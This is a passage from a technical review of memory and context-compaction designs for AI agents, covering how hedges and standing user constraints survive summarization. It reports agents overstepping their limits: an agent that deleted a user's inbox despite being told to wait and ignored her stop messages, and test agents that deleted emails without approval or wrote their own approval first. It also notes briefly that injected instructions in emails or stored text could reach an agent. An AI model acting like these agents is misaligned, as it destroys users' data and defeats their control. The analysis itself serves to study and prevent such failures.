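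On LongMemEval-S, MemFit answered 64.6% of questions correctly with GPT-4o mini, compared with 56.8% for the same model reading the full history and 53.6% for mem0. It was only 0.3 points ahead of LightMem, which rewrites conversations into memory entries, so this result doesn't show that verbatim storage is always more accurate. Piehl and Ye also tested MemFit on LoCoMo with one part removed at a time. Removing all summaries lowered accuracy with Google's Gemma 3 27B from 64.6% to 63.9%, a difference that could easily be chance, so most of MemFit's accuracy seems to come from the original turns.

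MemFit made 437 model calls to build the memory for all ten LoCoMo conversations, one for each segment summary, and then one call to answer each question. Including the questions, it made 81–87% fewer calls than the three systems that call a model as messages arrive. It used more input tokens per question, about 2,200 against 1,015 for LightMem. The complete runs cost almost the same at GPT-4.1 mini prices, $1.53 for MemFit and $1.46 for LightMem.

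A hedge can be stored and retrieved correctly and still be left out of the answer. Under MemFit's answer prompt, the model must give the shortest phrase that fully answers the question, and it must commit to the best-supported answer when the question is about what someone would probably do or prefer. A model with these instructions might well answer "No" to "Is the March backup complete?" One of the benchmark's scores measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so adding "Priya thinks it may not be" would usually lower the score. An agent that has to act on the answer needs a different prompt.

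### Facts with a link to their source

Eywa, the system that Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, describes, stores the evidence first and derives facts from it afterwards. It saves each user turn as a record that later steps may not alter. Simple rules pick out names, dates, amounts, quotations and similar details. A language model then proposes facts, and each fact f has to pass four checks before Eywa accepts it:

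V(f) = V_support ∧ V_hard ∧ V_subject ∧ V_act

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a fact that fails any one check is rejected or marked for repair. V_support requires the fact to share enough wording with the source. V_hard requires exact values such as dates and amounts to match. V_subject checks that the person or thing the fact is about appears in the source or among known names, and V_act checks that the fact keeps the source's negation and uncertainty.

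"The March backup is incomplete" would probably pass the first three checks because it repeats most of the user's words, changes no date and has the right subject. Only V_act could catch the missing "may", so it is the part of Eywa most relevant to preserving hedges, but Joshi reports no separate test of it. In an audit of all the checks together, 11 of 132 proposed facts were rejected, mostly for too little shared wording or for invented values.

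Eywa's default search also doesn't normally show the reader the original turn. It returns the short facts, with links for anyone who wants to inspect a fact later. It can add excerpts of the original conversation for some kinds of question, including lists, counts, exact details and recommendations. "Can I delete the old server?" is a yes-or-no question, which is not on that list. If the extractor had produced an unqualified statement and the checks had let it through, the agent could decide from that statement without seeing the user's actual words, even though the fact linked to them.

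*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) gives the model reading the memory more freedom to follow links. It describes three stores: a timeline of events, a graph that connects people and projects, and a set of documents built from the user's curated notes. Every item records its origin, its creation time and a pointer to its evidence. A small classifier first decides whether the current message needs memory. If it does, a model searches all three stores, opens the items that look useful, and can open the raw conversation behind them.

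The system also requires that an answer cite only items the model opened, and that each claim have support from at least one cited item. If the model can't meet these requirements, it must decline to answer. In a good run on the server example, the model would find the event "user discusses the March backup", open the original turn and answer: "Not yet. The user said to wait until Priya confirms."

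Zhu and Wu overstate the rule's effect when they claim that it structurally excludes fabrication. Software can enforce the first half of the rule because it has a list of what the model opened, but the model still judges whether an item supports a claim. The rule also accepts derived items as citations, so an answer could satisfy it by citing an event that reads "March backup incomplete". The model opens the raw conversation only when an event seems to need more detail, and a sentence that has lost its hedge looks complete. The classifier could also misclassify "finish the clean-up" as a request that needs no memory.

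The developers' own results for the three linked systems are as follows.

| | MemFit | Eywa | Agent Zero Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo accuracy (answering model) | 72.4% (GPT-4.1 mini) | 90.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 93.6% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| LongMemEval accuracy (answering model) | 64.6% (GPT-4o mini) | 88.2% (GPT-4o) | 95.6% (GPT-5.5) |
| Tokens per LoCoMo question | about 2,200 | about 4,300 | about 45,800 |
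| What the reader mainly sees | original turns | extracted facts | extracted items, with originals on request |

These scores can't be used to rank the designs because the answering models differ greatly in ability, the judges differ too, and Eywa's LongMemEval figure measures whether the retrieved material was sufficient. The token figures aren't fully comparable either. MemFit's figure covers the answering call with Gemma 3, Eywa's covers only the retrieved memories, and Agent Zero Memory's covers the whole search.

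Still, 45,800 tokens is more than an entire LoCoMo conversation, which An puts at about 26,000, so for histories of that size Agent Zero Memory processes more text than a model that reads everything once. A caching discount on most of those tokens brings the average cost to about 4.7 cents per question. Searching makes more sense for longer histories. On LongMemEval, where histories are about 115,000 tokens long, the same system used about 12,200 tokens per question with GPT-5.5 and cost 3.5 cents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro it cost under 0.2 cents and scored 92.2%.

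None of the three evaluations tests whether a hedge or a condition survives. LoCoMo and LongMemEval mostly ask for plain facts, such as when someone did something or what a user prefers now. Eywa's developer also ran a 70-question technical benchmark on following instructions. The system averaged 76.7%, but the result doesn't separate conditional instructions from unconditional ones. A system could therefore score above 90% on these benchmarks even if it removed every hedge, for example by changing "may" to "is".

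### Clearing old outputs and leaving the messages alone

An agent can also shorten its context by replacing old tool outputs with a short placeholder, such as "output removed; run the command again to see it", and leaving the user's and model's messages unchanged. Tirmazi and colleagues describe a step of this kind in Claude Code, which trims large tool outputs. This method needs no search or extra model call, and it keeps the qualifiers in the user's words because no model rewrites them.

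How much space this frees depends on what fills the context. In He's research example, the eight review documents made up nearly all of the context, so replacing them with placeholders would have freed most of the space and left every user message intact. The session with the server note is similar, since several hours of logs surround one short remark. In a long conversation with few tool calls, placeholders would free little space, and the agent would soon need another method.

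The protection also depends on where the qualifier arrived. Suppose the agent used a tool to read an email in which Priya wrote "the March backup may be incomplete," and the model then remarked "Priya says the backup is incomplete." Clearing the tool output removes her sentence but keeps the model's unqualified version. The agent can repair this if the placeholder identifies the email and the agent can reopen it. If the output came from a web page that has since changed, the original wording is gone. It would be safer to keep outputs that contain people's statements and to clear material the agent can reproduce, such as logs and file listings.

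### What existing products keep

The coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI go straight to a summary, while Claude Code tries trimming first. The stored transcript helps only an agent that can search it and has a reason to do so.

Memory products also differ in how much of the original record they keep. According to a comparison by Zhu and Wu, Memobase, which keeps a profile of each user, deletes the raw messages once it has processed them. Mastra's memory compresses the history into a running log and removes superseded entries when it rewrites the log. mem0 overwrites or deletes a stored fact when a newer one contradicts it. Supermemory keeps the piece of source text behind each memory, and Zep marks an outdated link as no longer valid instead of deleting it. These descriptions come from a competitor, and products change quickly, so they are worth checking against the current documentation.

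If the server note were wrong about the backup, no one using Memobase could correct it from the conversation, because Memobase no longer stores the conversation. With Supermemory or Zep, someone could still look up what the user wrote.

### When the search misses the turn

A verbatim store can keep every word and still fail, because the reader sees only what the search returns. Piehl and Ye measured this on LoCoMo, with ten items retrieved per question. At least one turn with necessary evidence was retrieved for 82.5% of questions. For questions that needed evidence from several sessions, all of the necessary turns were retrieved only 26.2% of the time.

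To decide whether to delete the server, the agent may need both the user's note to wait for Priya's confirmation and the later message reporting it. If the search finds only the note, the agent waits for a confirmation that has already come, which is annoying but safe. If it finds only the message "Priya says the backup is fine", the agent may delete the server without seeing the instruction, which would be right here only by luck. The dangerous outcome is that the search finds neither and returns a log line showing that the backup job finished, because the agent may then delete the server without Priya's confirmation.

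MemFit argues that old and new statements about a subject tend to share words, so a search that finds one will probably find the other, and postponing the choice between them "costs nothing". That holds for a message like "Priya confirmed the March backup", but not for "all good, go ahead", sent three days later, which doesn't name its subject. Searches in StaleBench also often returned outdated versions, which is another reason for caution.

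Better search prevents some errors, but not all. With Agent Zero Memory, combining keyword and embedding search raised LongMemEval accuracy to 95.2%, from 94.0% with embeddings alone and 93.4% with keywords alone. In Eywa's LongMemEval run, 39 of the 59 remaining errors came from stored facts that the search missed or dropped before the answer, and another 12 came from facts that the system had never extracted.

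These figures all come from benchmarks that supply a question, such as "When did Caroline join the group?", whose words point towards the answer. An agent in the middle of a clean-up has no such question. Before it takes its next step, such as "delete the old server", it needs to search for objections to that step. A designer can require this search before every deletion, but there is no clear moment to search for a less obvious constraint, such as one on the tone of an email. Retrieval is therefore a poor substitute for keeping standing instructions in the context.

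### Why a surviving source still matters

Even a store that the agent rarely consults makes it possible to correct errors. The agents in Kwon's *Reclaim Evaluation* had no source to go back to, so careful reasoning could not recover the truth and escalating was the best they could do. The work's subtitle, "A lossy memory is worse than an empty one", fits the server case. An agent that remembers "re-run the backup, then delete the old server" has no reason to ask about the backup, whereas an agent with no memory of it would have to ask.

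If the original turn is stored, an agent, a user or an engineer can compare the stored conclusion with what the user wrote. Eywa's design lets a developer rerun the extraction with a better prompt and replace the faulty facts. When counting errors, An distinguishes a fact missing from every artifact, which can't be recovered at reading time, from a poor search over complete text, which can be improved later without changing the store.

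The comparison only happens if something triggers it, and most models in Kwon's tests did not use the original wording without a warning. A designer could make the agent open the source before any action that is hard to undo. For the server note, this takes one lookup and about twenty extra tokens, which is very little compared with the work of restoring a deleted server.

### Privacy and deletion

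The same completeness creates risks for the people in the record. A summary of a working session might leave out a colleague's illness, a password pasted by mistake or an angry remark about a manager. A verbatim store keeps all three and makes them searchable. Piehl and Ye warn that somebody could use such a store to track or profile a person. They also warn that malicious text from a conversation stays in the store and can later reach the model as evidence. Agent Zero Memory lets a whole organization share one memory, so more people and agents can reach each remark. These risks are inferred from the designs, not from measurements of how often private details leak.

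Deleting a turn also means removing its content from every index and summary that contains it. In MemFit, the operator has to remove the turn from both indexes and write a new summary of the segment, since the old one may repeat the private detail. In Eywa, the operator has to clean the source record, the derived facts, an embedding index and a graph, and possibly logs and backups. Joshi treats deletion as a design requirement but reports no test of it across all of these places. The links between facts and their source turns help, because they identify which facts came from the deleted turn. If a system extracts facts and discards the source, there is less text to delete, but it may be impossible to tell which facts a given remark produced.

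Keeping a history for auditing can also conflict with a request to erase it. As future work, Zhu and Wu propose gradually giving old experience less weight instead of deleting it, with markers that preserve a record for auditors. That suits outdated lessons about how a user works, but it would not satisfy somebody who wants a remark erased, because the text stays on disk even if searches give it less weight.

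In the server note, Priya's comments are in the same turn as the user's instruction not to delete the server. If she asks for her comments to be erased, deleting the whole turn would also erase that instruction. An operator would instead have to remove her name and her doubt and keep a restriction such as "Don't delete the old server until the user says the backup has been checked". This rewrites a qualifier, so the operator should confirm the new wording with the user before deleting the original.

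## A separate list of the user's standing constraints

An instruction such as "don't delete anything until I confirm" applies at every step, including steps where the agent has no reason to search its old messages. To protect such instructions, a designer can have the agent keep the user's standing constraints in a short list, separate from the summary, and add the list back to its context after every compaction. Wang and colleagues built such a list and a test suite, ConPACT, that measures how much compaction loses without one.

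### The inbox experiment

Their work discusses an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting anyway. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says that this had worked in a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and the instruction was lost. Goldman (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt. The account of the cause is Yue's own, and it doesn't explain why the agent ignored several messages she sent during the deletions telling it to stop.

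Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with 460 emails, most of them from the public archive of the energy company Enron. The agent, running on gpt-oss-120b, had to suggest deletions but not act until told to. The inbox was about 157,000 tokens long, and the agent compacted its context once, when the context passed 100,000 tokens. From then on, a script replied to the agent with phrases such as "Keep going" and "Continue", none of which approved a deletion. The researchers continued each of 20 summaries five times, with a different phrase each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

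The agent deleted emails in 30 of these sessions after compaction and in none before it. When the first message after compaction restated the constraint, the number fell to 13. Five sessions continued from each summary, so the 100 sessions carry less information than 100 independent ones would. The comparison is still fair, since both versions continued from the same summaries with the same phrases.

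Losing the constraint therefore probably caused many of the deletions, but not all. In one of the 13 remaining failures, the agent wrote an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step. The phrase "Keep going" may also have misled the agent, because it sounds like permission after a summary that describes the task as deleting promotional email.

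### Five types of constraint in three kinds of session

The inbox experiment covers a single instruction. ConPACT has 15, which Wang and colleagues wrote by hand, three for each of five types:

- Action constraints limit what the agent may do, such as sending emails on the user's behalf.
- Information constraints limit what it may reveal or pass on, such as the user's phone number.
- Process constraints govern how it works, for instance by requiring a web search before every answer.
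- Preference constraints decide between equally good answers, such as metric over imperial units.
- Output constraints govern the form of the reply, such as bullet points only.

The tests placed each constraint in histories of about 100,000 tokens from three sources. WildChat histories join real conversations with ChatGPT and contain about 257 user messages each. Hermes Agent histories record an agent using tools and contain about nine user messages each. OpenResearcher histories each record one long research task that starts from a single user message. Fifty histories per source and 15 constraints give 750 tests of each compaction method. The constraint is normally in the first user message and begins "For the rest of this session".

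The compliance test described earlier gives the model two responses to choose from. Since an agent at work has no such menu, Wang and colleagues repeated the compliance test on six of the constraints with a model that could write freely and call tools. It complied in 27.8% of cases when the history contained no constraint, in 31.8% after ordinary compaction, and in 99.7% when the constraint stood directly after the summary. Effective retention divides the gain from the compacted constraint by the gain from the appended one:

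(31.8 − 27.8) / (99.7 − 27.8) = 4.0 / 71.9

That is just under 6%, compared with about 11% for the same six constraints in the two-option test. Both figures leave out much uncertainty. The judging model could not classify some of the free responses, and depending on how one counts them, the true value could be anywhere from −9% to 9%.

An effective retention of a few per cent shouldn't count as partial success. LLMLingua-2, a tool that shortens text by deleting individual words, scored between 2.7% and 7.8% across the three settings despite keeping none of the constraints. Shortening the history evidently changes the reader's choices a little even when no part of the constraint survives.

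### How much ordinary compaction keeps

The table gives retention for each compaction method, with the separate list in the last row. "Anthropic" and "Pi" are the two summary prompts described earlier.

| Method | Hermes Agent | OpenResearcher | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
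| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Pi | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |
| Separate list | 93.7% | 95.1% | 90.3% |

Wang and colleagues' headline figure of 17% average retention is the mean of the 24 results above the last row. It depends heavily on which results are included. The mean falls to about 6% without GPT-5.4 mini, which they tested on longer histories and fewer cases. If only the two methods that write no summary are excluded, it rises to about 23%.

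The spread of results is more useful to a designer than the mean. With the Pi prompt, which has a heading for constraints, GPT-5.4 mini kept 98.0% of constraints in the research sessions but only 6.7% in the chats. A team that tested only on research tasks would wrongly conclude that its summaries reliably kept the user's constraints.

Wang and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. Retention on Hermes Agent histories was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew. Position also mattered. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, a constraint survived in 36% of cases when it was in the first user message, 57% when it was in the middle one and 80% when it was in the last. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised survival to 59% for the first message and 70% for the middle one, but left it almost unchanged at 81% for the last. They conclude that retention depends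 on the distance between the constraint and the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the history. This is bad for standing constraints, since people tend to state them at the start.

Users can make a constraint a little more likely to be kept by repeating or rewording it. Repetition helped most over the first ten repeats and made no further difference after about 30. With the Anthropic prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded constraints. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised this to 22.0%, adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 18.5%, and adding both raised it to 24.1%. Process constraints were kept least often overall, and preferences tended to be kept most often.

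Hand-written constraints inserted into someone else's conversation may be unusually easy to lose, so Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (requests for changes to a piece of software), along with records of agents working on those issues. Language models found and labelled the constraints, and the researchers checked them by hand. Summaries kept between 21% and 29% of them, so the artificial set-up doesn't fully explain the loss. Compliance stayed above 80% even with LLMLingua-2, which kept under 1% of the constraints, apparently because the model would often have chosen the compliant response anyway.

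### Constraint loss with stronger agents

Most of ConPACT's writer models are small or mid-sized, and they summarize histories they did not produce. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested leading models of early 2026 that summarized their own work on tasks lasting hours. Their evidence on constraints comes mainly from ProgramBench, where the agent receives a program it can run but not read and must write its own version. The first user message sets three rules: don't copy the original program into the submission, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation.

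The agents ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool whose summary prompt calls for "constraints, or preferences that should persist". The summaries still omitted many of the rules.

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number of rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

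A language model counted the losses. A person who labelled 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with it, but where they differed, the model had usually missed losses, so the real losses may be slightly larger.

The first summary in a run lacked 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to each summary building on the one before, so that a lost rule doesn't come back. That is surely part of the cause, but the mix of models also differs between early and late summaries. At the setting that triggered compaction earliest, Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, so the late summaries come largely from the GPT models, which dropped more than one rule from the start.

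Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions from a collection called SWE-chat, in which people had given the agent 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints (75.5% according to a second judging model), far more than in ConPACT. Much of the difference is probably due to what counts as a constraint. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints described a feature to build, which any useful summary of the work has to mention, and the summaries dropped only 6.2% of these. They dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Even those losses are smaller than most of ConPACT's, but we can't tell why from the two papers because the sessions, models and summary prompts all differ.

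The loss of a user's constraint is easy to overlook because it barely affects whether the agent finishes its task. Salle and colleagues found that the two models with the largest context windows scored about the same no matter how early they compacted. An agent can reread its files to recover what it has built, but a rule the user typed once usually isn't in any file.

### How the separate list works

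The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose takes the job of remembering constraints away from the summarizer. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, runs alongside the main agent and maintains a register, which is simply a list of constraints. It needs a prompt but no special training, and it works as follows:

1. After each user message, the small model receives the message, the assistant's previous reply and the current register. It uses the reply only to work out what phrases such as "do that going forward" refer to, and the register only to avoid duplicates.
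2. It asks whether the message contains an instruction that would still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later. If that isn't clear, it records nothing.
3. For each instruction that passes, it writes a one-sentence version and copies a short piece of the user's wording as evidence.
4. The system stores the new entries apart from the conversation. When the agent compacts, the system places the register after the summary.

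The register never passes through the summarizer, so repeated compaction doesn't degrade it. The long tool outputs that obscure a constraint in an ordinary history don't affect it either, because the small model never reads them. Processing takes roughly 0.05 seconds per user message in the Hermes Agent and WildChat tests, on a server with a workstation graphics card.

The register kept between 90.3% and 95.1% of the constraints, while a compaction prompt that specifically asked for constraints kept less than 40% on WildChat.

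A register can also work better than never compacting, because it puts the constraint after the summary instead of leaving it far back in the history. When Qwen3-30B read the full Hermes Agent histories, it complied in 44.5% of cases without the constraint and 45.7% with it, so an instruction 100,000 tokens back had almost no effect. When the constraint followed a summary, it complied in 99.9% of cases. Gemma 4 E4B showed the same pattern.

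Parts of the test made the task easier. An OpenResearcher history has only one user message, so the small model had to find the constraint in a single text. The standard wording, "For the rest of this session", also nearly answers the question in the model's prompt. Wang and colleagues give no separate results for vaguer wording or for the 126 constraints from GitHub. Action constraints, such as those against unwanted emails and deletions, had the lowest average retention, at 88.2%. Their retention fell to 82.7% in the WildChat histories, where the register missed about one in six.

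The paper doesn't report how long the register gets or how often it collects false entries. Length is unlikely to be a problem, because the suite's constraints run from seven to 24 words, so twenty entries would take a few hundred tokens, about as much as one of the shorter summaries. False entries are more of a worry. If the small model wrongly recorded an instruction from 2% of the messages in a WildChat history, the register would contain about five constraints that the user never meant to last, and the agent would see them after every compaction. The cautious prompt should keep the rate of false entries down, but a retention score doesn't measure that rate, because a register that copied every sentence would score 100%.

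### Constraints that change or end

The small model can only add entries to the register, and Wang and colleagues describe no step that edits or removes them. Suppose the register contains "Don't delete the old server until Priya confirms" and the user later writes "Priya has confirmed, go ahead". This message sets no lasting instruction, so the small model would record nothing and the old entry would stay. While the confirmation is in the recent context, the agent can work out that the restriction has lapsed. But if the next compaction leaves the confirmation out of the summary, the agent will go on protecting the server.

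Constraints that the user later changes are harder to handle. One of ConPACT's constraints tells the agent to make changes without asking, and another tells it to wait for approval before every change. A user might well begin a session with one and switch to the other. The register would then contain both, without dates, and the reader model could tell which came later only if the system preserves their order and the model infers it from that order. The small model might also leave out a smaller revision, such as "ask me only before deleting folders", if it wrongly treated it as a paraphrase of an existing entry. ConPACT places only one constraint in each history, so it tests none of these cases.

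An extension could let the small model mark an entry as closed and quote the message that closed it. The model could then also make the opposite error, since misreading "all good" could remove a protection that the user still wanted. For an entry that guards against deletion, the agent could ask the user before closing it. Neither paper tests a register whose entries can be closed.

### What the list leaves out

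Testing whether an instruction would apply to an unrelated request separates constraints on the whole session from instructions for one task. "Always use metric units" passes easily. The ProgramBench rules might not, because "don't copy the original program" doesn't apply to an unrelated request, and the small model's prompt excludes instructions for the current task. The server note might also fail, because it concerns one server and one deletion. Yet the agent must keep these restrictions while the task is running. A coding agent would need a broader test, such as whether the instruction still applies at the next step of the current task, but that would probably let in more false entries.

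The register would also lose the reason behind the server note, because its prompt excludes background facts that imply no constraint on behaviour, such as "Priya thinks the March backup may be incomplete". A language model rewrites the instruction as one sentence, and it could drop "until she confirms" just as a summary might. None of the 15 test constraints ends with a particular event, so the retention figures are little help in estimating how often this would happen. The short quotation from the user's message offers some protection if it includes the condition and the system shows it to the reader model.

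The register also omits conditions that never appear in a user message. Priya might write to the agent directly and ask it to keep the server until Friday, or a project file might contain an instruction not to edit a certain folder. Both would reach the agent as tool output, which the small model doesn't read. The register would also omit Priya's confirmation if it came by email.

If the register is drawn only from user messages, an instruction in a stranger's email, such as "from now on, forward all invoices to this address", can't enter it. Drawing on emails and files too would risk letting such instructions in, so the system would need some way to decide whose instructions to include.

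### Constraints that the agent has and breaks

Keeping a constraint in the context doesn't guarantee that the agent obeys it, as the 13 sessions with unauthorized deletions after a reminder show. That rate is well above what the two-option test would suggest, but in that test the model makes one decision directly after reading the constraint. In the inbox test, the reminder came in the first message after compaction and moved further back as the agent worked through many more emails. Placing the register at the end of the context on every call, instead of only after a compaction, would keep it close to the decision, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

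Salle and colleagues looked for the same gap by checking what agents did after each summary. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of the 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). In the SWE-chat sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). Both comparisons suggest that dropping a constraint makes a violation more likely, but there were so few violations that either difference could easily be due to chance. Keeping a constraint in the summary is not enough on its own, since agents violated 26 that were still there. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the rules best of the three models, and in 10 of the 12 ProgramBench runs where it broke one, it had already done so before the first compaction.

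Software can enforce some action constraints when the model fails to follow them. The delete tool in the inbox experiment ran whenever the agent called it. If the program had refused those calls until the user approved them, none of the 30 sessions could have ended in a deletion, whatever the summary contained. This works when a constraint corresponds to a particular tool, but not for a constraint like "use the primary source when you cite something". It is also harder with an agent that has general access to a computer. The screenshot of Yue's conversation shows her agent deleting email by running terminal commands, which blocking a single delete tool would not have stopped.

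## Labelled fields for source, certainty and date

The constraint register leaves out Priya's doubt about the March backup, so a memory system would have to store the doubt as a fact and keep its qualifiers inside the entry. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tests whether qualifiers survive more often in labelled fields than in an aside within the sentence.

### The same note in two forms

Kwon's format has four fields. Filled in for the server note, with an invented date, the record might read:

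```
CLAIM: The March backup is incomplete
SOURCE: Priya, as reported by the user
CERTAINTY: hedged
AS_OF: 2 April 2026
```

The same information in a bracketed aside would be:

> The March backup is incomplete (per Priya, as reported by the user; hedged; as of 2 April 2026).

CERTAINTY takes one of four values: asserted, hedged, rumor or unverified. Kwon hypothesized that when a model shortens a text, it treats an aside as phrasing it can cut and a labelled line as content. The paper compares the format to languages whose grammar requires speakers to mark how they know what they are saying. English makes this marking optional, so the words that express it are easy to drop.

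The record covers only half of the note. The other half, "Don't delete the old server until she confirms," is an instruction rather than a claim, and none of the four fields holds a condition, so it still has to go in the constraint register.

The CLAIM line also states the doubtful claim without qualification. If a later rewrite keeps only that line, it reproduces the first sentence of the bad summary. Even if all four lines survive, a reader model may ignore a tag beside an unqualified statement, as Kwon's access-control tests showed. Writing "may be incomplete" in the CLAIM line as well would be a simple precaution, although the experiments don't test it.

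### A repair that changed nothing

Kwon first tried to repair ordinary notes. In ten sessions, a model took notes and then compressed them into memory. A program compared each note with its source, and when a qualifier seemed to be missing, the model had to put it back. This happened for eight of the ten notes and added 23.4% to the input tokens. It didn't change the final verdict on any note.

The model usually restored the qualifier as an aside, such as "(per informal report)", and the compression step then removed it again. A few repaired notes happened to have the qualifier on a labelled line. Three of the four labelled qualifiers survived compression, compared with none of the four asides. The notes also differed in wording and length, so the pilot proved little, but the result was a reason to run a controlled comparison.

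### Sixty claims, each written twice

For that comparison, Kwon wrote 60 claims of seven kinds, including project news, medical details, schedules and estimates. Each claim came with a source and a degree of certainty, on labelled lines in one version and in brackets in the other. The wording was otherwise the same. One claim was that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and its source was the patient's adult son. The notes had no AS_OF line, and the printed examples describe certainty in free text, so the experiment tested neither the date field nor the four fixed values.

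The writer model received each note among seven unrelated ones, such as the new time of a weekly meeting. It had to compress all eight into at most 25 words or, in a harder setting, 12. The unrelated notes and their positions were the same for both versions of a claim. In a separate call, the same model was given only the compressed text and the claim, and judged whether the text presented the claim as established fact, qualified it or left it out. Three runs at each word limit gave 360 compressions per form and model.

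The table shows how often the claim was still there with a qualification.

| Writer model | Labelled fields | Bracketed aside | Difference in points (95% interval) | Claims favouring fields / aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% | +15.8 (10.8 to 20.6) | 37 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% | +15.3 (8.9 to 21.9) | 30 / 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 28.6% | 13.1% | +15.6 (11.4 to 20.0) | 38 / 1 |

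The last row is a pre-registered replication. Before running it, Kwon published the new claims, a predicted difference of 8 to 25 points and the rule for deciding whether the effect had replicated. Kwon therefore could not have picked claims already known to work, although the same person wrote both sets. The choice of claims matters, since an earlier set of ten, all about office work, gave a difference of only 3.7 points on each model, too small to distinguish from chance.

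Even with labelled fields, Haiku lost the qualifiers about 70% of the time and Sonnet lost them 44% of the time. A claim can fail this test by being stored as a plain fact or by being dropped entirely. The first is usually more dangerous because the agent may act on the claim. At the 25-word budget, Haiku stored 11% of the labelled claims as plain facts and dropped 45%, compared with 28% and 52% of the bracketed claims. At 12 words, the pooled figures imply that Haiku kept the qualifiers in only about 17% of cases with labels and 8% without.

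At looser budgets the effect is small, and Kwon makes no claim for it there. When the strongest model in an early test had more room, it kept every qualifier in both forms. A product that stores each remark as a separate entry may have that much room. A compaction summary has hundreds of tokens but must cover a whole session, so it's hard to say which of Kwon's budgets is closest to its own.

The labels add about 12 characters to each note, or roughly three tokens. A thousand notes would need about 3,000 extra tokens, and the full format would need slightly more because it adds a CLAIM label and a date. The format needs no extra model call if the writer model fills in the fields as it writes the note. In a pilot with ten notes, a model filled in every field this way, and the number of stored memories that kept their qualifiers rose from three to seven. Kwon's own checking program scored that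 pilot, and ten notes are too few to give a reliable rate.

The main results have firmer evidence, but they come from one independent researcher, two models from one company and short, matched English notes. Each model also judged its own compressions. Kwon had Haiku re-score 1,941 stored memories from the runs completed by then, and the verdicts agreed 98% of the time, but a judge from the same family could share the same bias. A word-matching program, which uses no model, also scored the labelled form higher on both models. Kwon then labelled 50 memories by hand and agreed with the judge on 43, but that sample is too small to confirm the size of the effect.

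### Labels, wording and length

The labelled form differs from the aside in several ways at once. It has labels, puts the qualifiers on their own lines, drops the brackets and is slightly longer. Kwon therefore tested four more forms on the same claims. The table applies all six to a shortened server note. Its retention figures are the rates for the bracketed aside plus Kwon's reported differences.

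| Form | Average length | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The March backup is incomplete (per Priya; unconfirmed). | 103 characters | 14% | 41% |
| The same, followed by "Filed with the rest." | 125 characters | 15% | 31% |
| Three lines without labels: the claim / from Priya / unconfirmed | 101 characters | 21% | 43% |
| The March backup is incomplete. Per Priya; unconfirmed. | 103 characters | 21% | 54% |
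| The March backup is incomplete. This came from Priya. It is unconfirmed. | 120 characters | 34% | 54% |
| Three lines with labels: the claim / SOURCE: Priya / CERTAINTY: unconfirmed | 115 characters | 30% | 56% |

Adding labels to the three plain lines raised retention by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Added length didn't help on either model. The padded aside, the longest form, did no better than the plain aside on Haiku and did worse on Sonnet. The word-matching program showed no such drop on Sonnet, so the safe conclusion is only that padding doesn't help.

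Replacing "Per Priya; unconfirmed" with two complete sentences added 12.5 points on Haiku but only 0.6 on Sonnet, which had already got most of its gain from taking the words out of brackets. Testing only one of the models would have led to the wrong general rule about wording, so a developer should test a format on the model that will write the memories.

The evidence that labels work better than plain lines also has a weakness, because it depends on Claude models' judgments. The word-matching program found almost no benefit from labels (−1.1 points on Haiku and +0.3 on Sonnet), probably because it searches for hedging words and cannot detect an entry such as "CERTAINTY: rumor".

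Full sentences kept the qualifiers about as well as labelled fields did on both models, and the experiment was too small to show which is better. Someone who dislikes capitalised labels could write "This came from Priya. She isn't sure." The remaining advantage of labels is that a program can find and check the fields.

### When two sources disagree

Suppose Priya thinks the backup may be incomplete but a colleague, Tom, says it is fine. The SOURCE line would have to read something like "Priya says incomplete, Tom says complete", which is the kind of clause the labels were meant to replace. CERTAINTY would need a value such as "contested", which isn't one of the four.

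Seven of Kwon's 60 claims had conflicting sources. For these, the labelled form's advantage fell to about 12 points on Haiku and disappeared on Sonnet. Three of the seven were among the six claims on which the labelled form did worst. A record could allow several sources, each with its own certainty, but Kwon didn't test that format.

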